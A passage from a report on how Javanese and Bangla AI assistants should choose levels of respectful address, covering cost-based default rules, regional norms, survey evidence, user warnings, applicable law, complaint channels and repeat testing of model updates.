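Plain krama may not be respectful enough for elders. For an adult audience, the developer could add a short, checked list of honouring words for the user's actions, such as *dhahar* and *tindak* ("go"). The Conversation's *Javanese millennials in Indonesia embrace local language varieties their way* lists both words at the highest level.

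One advantage of Indonesian is that many Javanese already use it this way. The questionnaire study *Is Krama Speech Level Still Alive in Millennial Circumstance?* found that millennials preferred Indonesian to krama when talking to someone older. Indonesian isn't entirely neutral, though, since the casual Indonesian of Jakarta would also be wrong for an elderly stranger. Answering every Javanese message in Indonesian would also largely defeat the purpose of a Javanese assistant.

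Formal Indonesian may work best for the opening message, which can ask what language and level the user wants. Asking in Javanese would require choosing a level before the user had answered. The options should be example sentences instead of the names of levels. The setting should apply only to how the assistant addresses that user, not to drafts. If a family shares a phone, the assistant should ask again when someone new starts using it.

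### A rule for choosing the default

If the developer can't ask, the choice depends on how many readers expect respect and how much each kind of mistake matters. Let *p* be the chance that a reader expects respect. A respectful default is better when

*p* × cost of disrespect > (1 − *p*) × cost of stiffness

Suppose that disrespect does four times as much harm as stiffness, and that a share *p* of readers expects krama, the respectful register. Krama is then the better default when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when more than one reader in five expects it. All the harm values and error rates in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for Javanese.

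This assumes that the model writes krama correctly. If 30 percent of its krama replies are faulty and each faulty reply costs 2, krama has an average penalty of 0.6 per reply, whoever reads it. The condition becomes 4*p* > (1 − *p*) + 0.6, and the threshold rises to 0.32. In general,

threshold = (cost of stiffness + fault rate × cost of a fault) ÷ (cost of disrespect + cost of stiffness)

If further training reduced the fault rate to 10 percent, the threshold would fall to 0.24. With a better model, using krama is therefore justified for a more mixed audience.

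A third option is to reply in Indonesian, which we assume carries a penalty of 1 for each reader because all of them would have preferred Javanese. The table shows the average penalty per reply.

| Chance that respect is expected | Ngoko | Krama | Indonesian | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Ngoko |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Indonesian |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Indonesian |
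| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Krama |

With these costs, ngoko is the best default when *p* is below 0.25, krama when it is above 0.6, and Indonesian in between.

The same arithmetic can be used to decide whether to ask users which register they want. If they answer accurately, the only remaining penalty is for faulty krama to those who want krama, or 0.6*p*. At a *p* of 0.3, asking reduces the average penalty from 1.2 with ngoko to 0.18, so it is worthwhile unless the question annoys people as much as a stiff reply would. At 0.95, asking reduces the penalty by only 0.08 compared with using krama for everyone, so a wedding hall that writes mostly to grandparents can skip the question.

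A serious weakness of the rule is that it minimises the average penalty regardless of who bears it. If 15 percent of an app's users are elders who expect krama, the average penalty is 0.6 for ngoko and 1.45 for krama, so the developer would choose ngoko and insult every one of those elders. It is fairer to apply the rule separately to each age group, at least where users have given their age.

A team could replace the invented penalties by showing sample replies to perhaps thirty speakers of different ages and asking how much each reply would bother them. The team should also watch whether the speakers continue the conversation, since the Swiss chatbot study suggests that people's stated preferences can differ from their reactions.

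Bangla is different because models can write *apni* easily, so a respectful default causes almost no grammatical errors. But sounding stiff may be a bigger problem there. *Apni* still suits an app for adults, and *tumi* suits one for children. Whichever the assistant starts with, it shouldn't switch without a reason.

### Regional norms and the decline of krama

Any estimate of *p* for "Javanese speakers" combines places with different customs. The rules in schoolbooks come from Central Java, especially the court cities of Yogyakarta and Surakarta. In *Polite vocabulary in the Javanese language of Surabaya*, Krauße (2018) draws on fieldwork in Surabaya in 2014 and 2015 and argues that the city has a simpler contrast between familiar and polite speech, much like *du* and *Sie* in German. Surabayans sound discourteous to people from Central Java, but Krauße disagrees that they are rude. A setting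 with two options would suit Surabayans better than one with four.

Banyumasan, the Javanese of western Central Java, has about 14 million speakers. They use krama more sparingly than people in the court cities, and when they do, it is often with strangers who seem to come from further east. An assistant that greets them in krama could sound as though it takes them for outsiders. Ngoko also varies by region. In Banyumasan, "this" is *kiye* and "good" is *maen*, while standard Javanese uses *iki* and *apik*.

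A single krama default could serve more places than a single ngoko default, provided that people understand it. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) cites research in which more than half the vocabulary could differ between cities in central and eastern Java, but it describes present-day krama as much the same across regions. However, many people don't understand krama. Krauße reports that eastern speakers who didn't grow up with polite vocabulary can't follow a krama conversation from Central Java.

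Regional differences in Javanese matter even within families. A taxi driver in Yogyakarta told Miyake that he and his wife speak Indonesian at home because she comes from East Java, and her Javanese would sound too rough in front of his parents. A developer who corrected her Javanese to the Yogyakarta standard would be siding with his parents. Reviewers from each region should set the politeness levels for users there.

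Krama is also losing speakers. The linguist Joseph Errington described its decline in Yogyakarta as early as 1998. According to Miyake, it is increasingly confined to ritual and the arts, while ngoko with a few politer words has become the most widely accepted style.

The youngest speakers may know even less of it. Phasa and Andriani (2026), in *Internal language shift in Javanese speech levels*, surveyed all 23 children aged 7 to 10 in a village in Bojonegoro, East Java, and observed six of them closely. In one conversation, a nine-year-old boy uses a mixture of ngoko and Indonesian to tell a 54-year-old neighbour about a phone. Parents scold children for speaking wrongly but seldom explain the mistake. Phasa and Andriani blame digital media for a shift away from krama, but a study of one age group at one time can't establish that. Some of these children may not have learned krama yet.

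If the decline continues, fewer users will expect an assistant to address them in krama, so developers should review their defaults every few years. But demand for help with drafting krama could grow, because young adults who never learned it still have grandparents, and perhaps future in-laws, who expect it.

### Whether using the levels entrenches hierarchy

Some Javanese have objected to the levels themselves. Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, doubted that people could mix freely in a language with so many variants. In a passage quoted in ABS-CBN's *How Javanese failed to become Indonesia’s national language*, he asked which level everyone should speak if status were not to matter. Miyake cites the novelist Pramoedya Ananta Toer in connection with the view that the levels are feudal. Miyake suggests that this association has led many urban, middle-class Javanese to prefer Indonesian.

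Their objection has a historical basis. *TINGKAT TUTUR DALAM BUDAYA 'JAWA' DAN 'BATAK'* explains that nobles traditionally spoke ngoko to commoners, who had to answer in krama inggil. Something similar survives in one of the Magelang recordings, where a household servant speaks krama to her employer, who answers in ngoko.

Public officials have defended the levels as heritage. In October 2026 Taj Yasin Maimoen, the deputy governor of Central Java, said that speaking Javanese forms good manners, which young people should inherit as part of their identity. The province still has a rule that its officials should use Javanese on Thursdays. At the same event Abdul Mu'ti, the minister for primary and secondary education, said that the levels teach people to know their place in a conversation and respect others, and that language is a matter of habit. Harian Jogja's *Taj Yasin Ungkap Cara Pemprov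 Jateng Lestarikan Bahasa Jawa* (2026), a promotional article, reports both speeches.

Defenders of the levels have sometimes required their use. *Strictly Javanese at language congress* (Harsaputra and Boediwardhana, 2011) reports that a 2011 Javanese language congress in Surabaya obliged all participants to speak the high form, wherever they came from. *Menjaga Bahasa Daerah, Merawat Identitas Budaya dan Kesantunan di Era Digital* (Claria, 2026) takes a milder position on Balinese, which has a comparable system. Claria accepts that languages naturally become simpler, but thinks it a real loss if young people no longer know the respectful forms.

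A developer can address much of both concerns by having the assistant use krama with every adult, rich or poor, and accept whatever level the user replies in. The egalitarian objection is mainly to one person owing respect that the other doesn't return. This default doesn't create that imbalance between people, because any lower position is the program's. Elders still get the respect they expect, and younger users still see krama in use.

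Using a person's job to choose the level would be much worse. An assistant that spoke krama to the employer and ngoko to the servant would be enforcing the old social hierarchy. Age and stated preference are better grounds. The assistant also shouldn't correct the level a user chooses unless the user wants to learn. Drafting is harder to reconcile with equality, because a servant who asks for help with a message to her employer probably wants the krama that the employer expects. The assistant should write in krama, since a lower level could come across as a protest she hadn't chosen to make, and she would bear the consequences.

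### What Indonesians want from regional-language technology

Developers have some survey evidence of what speakers want. For *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025) collected 861 replies to an online questionnaire between October and December 2024 and kept 811 as valid. The respondents came from 35 of Indonesia's 38 provinces and spoke 70 regional languages. Javanese speakers were the largest group, with 245.

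The respondents rated the importance of six technologies for their own language, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 (not important) to 1 (very important).

| Technology | Score |
|---|---|
| Search | 0.860 |
| Machine translation | 0.771 |
| Grammar checking | 0.696 |
| Text to speech | 0.684 |
| Speech to text | 0.678 |
| Digital assistants | 0.664 |

The translation score is less comparable with the others because it came from the number of reasons people ticked, not from a direct rating. Digital assistants came last, but about seven in ten people rated them important or very important.

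Most people wanted translation to help them understand a regional language. In the full set of replies, 72 percent considered translation from their language into Indonesian important, compared with 53 percent for the other direction. Asked what they would use an assistant for, 70 percent chose finding information and 60 percent chose help with learning. Fewer wanted it to correct their writing (40 percent), write texts such as letters (31 percent) or give health advice (22 percent).

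These answers suggest a sensible order of release. Search and translation into Indonesian come first, because they are popular and the model doesn't have to write at any Javanese speech level. Answering questions comes next, with a respectful default. Letter writing can come later, since fewer people want it and the sender suffers the consequences of a mistake.

The survey doesn't establish which register should be the default. Nearly 93 percent of respondents said their language has different words for peers and elders, but nobody asked them which an assistant should use. The sample also leaves out many of the people who would care most. Only 11 of the 861 respondents were over 60, and 83 percent had a university degree. Al Kautsar and colleagues recruited through universities, journalists and language teachers, and their online form excluded anyone without internet access. A team designing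 for elders would have to interview some in person.

Opinions also varied among Javanese speakers. Speakers of the Pandhalungan dialect, in East Java, were more interested in digital assistants and less interested in translation than speakers of the two other dialects the researchers compared. The reasons are unknown, which is another argument for talking to local users before building anything.

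### Uses to exclude or send to a native reviewer

Some messages are too important to leave to any default register. A developer should either exclude them or have a native speaker who speaks good krama approve each one before it is sent.

Official letters are the easiest to make safe because most follow a pattern. A native reviewer can approve a set of templates, and the model can fill in names, dates and places. Errors matter because the reader often outranks the sender and the letter stays on file, so a mistake can embarrass the sender for years. Central Java's Thursday rule may well lead officials with weak krama to ask chatbots for help, so the province would be a natural customer for such templates.

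A public assistant should decline to write speeches for ceremonies. Krama survives best in ritual, so the guests at a wedding or funeral are the listeners most likely to notice a mistake. The speaker can't take back what he has said in front of the hosts, and he may not fully understand the words he is reading. A family that wants a formal krama speech needs a person who knows the local custom.

An elder who feels insulted by health advice may stop cooperating, as the Swiss chatbot study suggests, but very refined vocabulary can obscure the advice. "Foot" is *sikil* in ngoko, *suku* in krama and *ampeyan* in krama inggil, according to the school textbook that Miyake examined. Miyake's copy of the textbook's list also gives *samparan* as the krama inggil word for both the sole of the foot and a tear, presumably because of a misprint. A model that learned from such a list could confuse the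 two meanings when advising a diabetic elder to check the soles of her feet for sores.

In health advice, clarity matters more than elegance. The safest course is to give the advice in formal Indonesian, or in Javanese that a nurse and a native reviewer have both approved, with a picture or a plain word beside any unusual term. Excluding health questions would be hard to enforce, because about a third of the people in the Indonesian survey had already asked a digital assistant about a health problem.

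Condolences need a reviewer because nearly every sentence concerns someone who is owed respect. Javanese has several words for "die", including the ngoko *mati*, the krama *pejah* and the krama inggil *seda*. Using *mati* for someone's father would be deeply offensive. The writer also has to address the widow in polite grammar, use honouring words for her and her husband, and use plain or humble words for the writer's own grief. Few bereaved families would point out an error, and the sender could hardly write again to correct it. Without a reviewer, a short message in Indonesian is kinder than an attempt at elaborate krama.

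Messages about money also belong on the list, at least when they go to someone of higher standing. The vegetable vendor's hint worked because he knew his customer and could watch her reaction. Automatic payment reminders are sent without that knowledge or feedback, so a native reviewer should approve their wording.

A team can lift a restriction once it has evidence for that particular use. If reviewers find no serious errors in 50 representative messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. With no serious errors in 300 messages, the upper limit is about 1 percent. That may be good enough for routine letters, but not for condolences, because one family in a hundred could still receive an insulting message.

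## Warning users and following up after release

Farhansyah and colleagues say users should know the models' limits with culturally sensitive language, but they don't specify who should tell users or what to tell them. A useful warning has to reach users before the harm is done and give them something they can do. Little of what developers publish would help a grandson who has drafted a message to his grandfather and needs to know, before he sends it, that it may be too casual and that his aunt should read it first.

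### What developers publish about Javanese and Bangla

Google lists the languages that all Gemini models can understand and that those producing text can also write. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives test scores for its Claude models. OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists menu languages, and the company's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a multilingual test. Featherless AI's *Sahabat-AI/Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT* (2025) summarizes the developers' description of the 70-billion-parameter version of Sahabat-AI, which GoTo and the telecoms company Indosat launched along with a chat service, according to Fortune (2025).

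| Developer | Javanese listed? | Bangla listed? | What the developer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Translated exam questions |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No scores by language |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Translated exam questions |
| Sahabat-AI | Yes | No | Regional language tasks, instruction following and Indonesian exam questions |

None of these language lists or test descriptions mentions honorifics, register or speech levels.

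The exam questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Anthropic reports each model's score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. For Bangla, which developers call Bengali, the figures range from 95.4 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The questions don't test how a model addresses people, but a buyer could easily take 99.2 percent to mean that the model writes Bangla almost as well as English.

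OpenAI hired professional translators for its version of the test. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* lists Bengali and Indonesian among the languages for GPT-5, but not Javanese. OpenAI's IndQA test, described in C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches IndQA*, is closer to everyday culture. Its 2,278 questions, written by 261 Indian experts, cover subjects from food to religion in 12 languages, including Bengali. Forms of address aren't one of its ten subject areas, though a few questions might touch on them.

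Developers' language lists cover different things. OpenAI's list gives the 59 languages available for ChatGPT's menus, but the models can write others, as GPT-4o did in the Javanese tests. Google's list covers writing, but "Javanese" is a single entry, so a buyer can't tell which levels Google meant.

Even so, a plain list of supported languages can prevent some mistakes. Google states that Gemma 2, the weakest model at naming Javanese levels, supports only English. In its model card for Llama 3.1, Meta listed eight supported languages, which did not include Javanese or Bangla. It also strongly discouraged developers from using the model to converse in other languages without further training and safeguards. In 2025, Meta added Indonesian to the list for Llama 4, but not Javanese or Bangla.

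The limitations developers do describe are mostly general. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* mentions hallucinations (invented facts) and occasional slowness, and refers readers to the previous model's card for more. Sahabat-AI's caveats also begin with hallucination. Its sample prompt is in ngoko: *Sopo wae sing ana ing Punakawan?* ("Who are the Punakawan?", the clown-servants of Javanese shadow theatre). Asking a machine in ngoko isn't rude, but a developer who tries the model with this prompt learns nothing about its krama, in which the question would start with *sinten* instead of *sopo*.

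Anthropic advises customers to test any language they plan to use, which is sound. It also suggests asking Claude for "idiomatic speech as if it were a native speaker" to make it more fluent. In Javanese this could well backfire, because so much of what native speakers say is in ngoko, the informal level.

### How people respond to general warnings

Many chat products display a warning that the assistant may make mistakes. Two experiments, both on factual or reasoning tasks, suggest that such warnings help a little.

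In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people solve logic problems or estimate quantities in pictures. The participants answered first on their own, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer or one of two other aids. The aids made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally no better at deciding when to trust the model.

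In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

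The second experiment suggests that a warning works better when it is attached to a particular answer and worded directly. But these participants could think a question through or, in the medical study, look things up. A user with weak krama can't check a draft in these ways, so a warning could help them less. I found no experiments on warnings about honorifics.

A general warning also can't show users which drafts to worry about. If one draft in 20 uses the wrong level of respect and the same warning appears under all 20, the user has to either check them all or trust them all. Most users will probably stop noticing the warning.

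### What a useful warning contains

A warning about register should name the language and levels tested, the usual direction of error, the uses affected, what the user can do, and the model version and test date. For a Javanese drafting tool, it could read:

> This assistant sometimes uses ngoko for people who expect krama. Before you send a message to an elder, a teacher or an official, ask someone who speaks good krama to read it, or send it in Indonesian. Tap the flag to report disrespectful wording. We tested version 3.1 in ngoko, krama and krama alus in October 2026.

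The app should show this warning in formal Indonesian on the drafting screen, once the user has named a reader who expects krama. A message to a school friend doesn't need it. The warning would do little good on the welcome page, because people would see it weeks before they need it.

A Bangla version needs the opposite warning and a different remedy: "This assistant may use *apni* for someone you call *tumi* or *tui*. Tell it which word you use for this person." Nearly any Bangla speaker can follow that advice without help.

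An organisation that buys the system needs more detail, because it has to decide where to use the assistant and who will check it. The next table is a sample notice for the wedding hall. All its details and figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 3.1, with instructions of 2 October 2026 |
| Test | 300 messages for readers in Yogyakarta, 12 to 16 October 2026 |
| Levels | 200 messages in krama or krama alus to elders, superiors and strangers; 100 in ngoko to friends and children |
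| Reviewers | Two native speakers per message, at least one of them over 60 |
| Errors | 14 of the 200 respectful messages and 3 of the 100 casual ones |
| Usual error | One or two ngoko words in a krama message |
| Most serious error | An honouring verb for the sender's own action, twice |
| Not tested | Ngoko alus, other dialects, conversations of more than five turns |
| Do not use for | Condolences and ceremonial speeches |
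| The buyer must supply | The reader's age group and relationship to the sender |
| Complaints | A named person, by telephone or message, with a reply within two working days |
| Next test | At the next change of model or instructions, and by April 2027 at the latest |

Separate results for each group of readers are more useful than one total. The overall error rate is under 6 percent (17 errors in 300 messages), but it is 7 percent for messages to elders, superiors and strangers, whom the hall writes to most. The list of what was not tested also matters, because without it a buyer in Surabaya would assume that the results apply there.

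A company that changes its model but keeps the old notice could warn users about the wrong error, because models can make different mistakes. In the level-naming test, Sailor2 overused the ngoko label, while Gemma 2 recognised 72 percent of the krama sentences and hardly any of the ngoko ones.

### Whether a warning shifts the burden to users

A developer that knows its assistant may insult elders, and responds by telling users to check the drafts, appears to be leaving quality control to the people least able to do it. The recipient, such as a bride's grandfather, is even worse off, because he never sees the warning and the sender can't accept the risk of an insult on his behalf.

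The objection is strong where users can't act on the warning. A notice is fair to a Bangla speaker who only has to tell the tool "I call her *tui*", but much less fair to a student in Jakarta with no relatives who speak krama. The tool should offer that student Indonesian or a template that a native speaker has approved. If it can offer neither, it shouldn't write the message.

Without the warning, though, users would face the same errors with less chance to avoid them. The developer should publish it and still accept responsibility for errors by correcting the message, apologising to the reader and fixing the cause. The burden is also easier to justify for an organisation, which can hire a reviewer and include the cost in its prices. The wedding hall shouldn't assume that passing the detailed notice on to its clients is enough.

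### Which duties are legally binding

No law discussed here mentions honorifics or speech levels, but several general rules affect what a developer must tell people. Some of the most frequently cited documents are only advice.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to give the organisations using them clear instructions. These must cover the system's capabilities and limits and, where appropriate, how well it performs for the groups it is meant for. Providers must also monitor the system after release. A system that marks school essays or screens job applicants in Bangla could fall under these rules, and older people could be one of the groups. An ordinary drafting assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

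These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as education and recruitment, they would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on them should check the dates in the current text of the Act.

Two other parts of the Act apply more widely. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limits, with exceptions for some open models. From August 2026, chatbots must also tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Developers outside Europe have to comply if they offer their systems there. A wedding hall in Yogyakarta with only local clients doesn't have to, but it can ask its supplier for the documentation that European customers receive.

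Indonesia's 1999 consumer protection law is more relevant to the hall. It requires businesses to give correct, clear and honest information about their goods and services, and gives consumers a right to have their complaints heard. It also forbids standard contract terms that transfer the business's responsibility to the consumer. A notice that helps users avoid errors fits this law well, but a line in the terms of service making users responsible for every insult might not be valid. How a court would treat a wrong speech level is unknown.

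Indonesia's guidance on AI itself is softer. A 2023 circular from the communications ministry sets out ethical values, including transparency and inclusiveness, for companies that use AI, but has no penalties of its own. The government was preparing presidential regulations on AI in 2025, and deployers should check whether these are now in force.

In Bangladesh, the consumer rights law of 2009 prohibits false advertising, so a paid service could be at risk if it advertises perfectly polite Bangla. But the law covers only a fixed list of services, such as telecommunications and health care, and excludes free ones, so a free chatbot probably falls outside it. Bangladesh's 2024 draft national AI policy created no duties.

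The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which includes Indonesia but not Bangladesh, issued a guide to AI governance in 2024 and an expanded version for generative AI in 2025. They encourage companies to be open about how they use AI and to listen to the people affected. Both are voluntary, so a company can follow them as good practice but shouldn't describe doing so as legal compliance.

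### A complaint channel that works in the user's own language

Developers' ordinary support channels are poorly suited to this kind of complaint. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* says people can write in their preferred language, but that the conversation will continue in English if that language isn't supported. A Javanese speaker could then have to explain an insult in English, where *kowe* and *panjenengan* are both "you". The first reply comes from a virtual assistant, which might repeat the mistake.

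A better channel starts with a flag beside each message and a few plain choices: "too casual", "too stiff", "disrespectful to someone mentioned" and "something sounds wrong". The last choice is important because many people can hear a mistake they can't name. Older users should be able to leave a voice message or call someone. A native speaker should write the first acknowledgement as a fixed text, because a generated apology in faulty krama would add to the offence.

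People who receive messages also need a way to complain, since they have no flag button. The wedding hall can put a staff member's name and number at the end of each message it sends. If a message addressed the grandfather in ngoko, someone senior should telephone him. When users send messages under their own names, the developer has to depend on the sender hearing about the problem, which often won't happen.

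Complaints therefore help a company find errors but don't show how common they are. Many offended people say nothing, like the woman who left the fruit shop. Suppose an assistant gets the level wrong in 500 messages a month, and one offended reader in 50 complains, so the company receives ten complaints. If the company receives six the next month, the assistant may have improved, or some of the people it offended may have stopped using it. People are probably even less likely to report excess formality.

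Each complaint record should include the message, the relationship between writer and reader, the level of respect specified in the instructions, and the model version. A reviewer can then tell whether the model failed to follow a correct instruction or the instructions didn't specify who the reader was.

### Regular samples and repeat tests

Native speakers have to read a sample of messages that nobody has complained about to estimate how often errors occur. A simple random sample can include too few messages to the readers who matter most. If a tenth of an app's messages go to elders, a random sample of 100 will include only about ten such messages. It is better to draw 50 messages to elders and 50 to everyone else, and report the error rate for each group separately.

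Suppose the reviewers find four errors among the messages to elders and one among the others, or 8 and 2 percent. The rate across all messages is then

0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 percent

Elders receive errors four times as often as other people, even though the overall figure looks acceptable. Bangla samples should include extra messages from older people to younger ones, where models tend to be too formal. Reviewers should see messages without names or other identifying details, and the company has to tell users that people may read their messages. Indonesian and European law also regulate the use of such personal data.

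Each model update needs its own test, and updates can come quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. A company that moved to each new version would have needed three repeat tests in about three and a half months. Where the supplier allows it, the company should stay on a fixed version until the new one passes. New instructions or a new word list can change the level of respect as much as a new model can, so they need the same test.

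The best comparison gives both versions the same scenarios and looks at which answers changed. Suppose the old version makes 15 errors in 300 messages and the new one makes 24. Treated as two unrelated samples, 5 and 8 percent are close enough that the difference could easily be chance. But suppose the new version corrected 3 of the old errors and introduced 12 others. If the update had made no real difference, each of the 15 changes would have been equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 12 being for the worse would be

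(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁵ = 0.018

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14 or 15 changes for the worse. Less than 2 percent is good reason to delay the update. The team should also run the old version twice, to see how many answers change without any update.

A second test can reuse past complaints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested new models on de-identified conversations in which users had reported factual errors. It measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the one reported. A Javanese team could do the same with honorifics. If a user had reported that a model used *maringi* for the sender's own giving, the team would check for that verb and then for any other honorific error, since a new model could replace *maringi* with something equally wrong.

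OpenAI cautions that error rates on such cases will be much higher than in normal use, because the cases were chosen for being difficult. The team should therefore keep these cases separate from its fixed set of scenarios. It should also add some new scenarios each round and keep them private, so that later models can't train on the answers.

The company should decide before the test what result would stop a release. For the wedding hall, one message calling a client's grandfather *kowe* could be enough to stop it, whatever the average score. After each test, the company should update the figures and date in the notice and keep a record of corrections. OpenAI's card has a dated list of changes, including health scores revised after OpenAI found that it had set up a test wrongly. The company should tell buyers who relied on an earlier notice about corrections directly, since few will reread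 the page.
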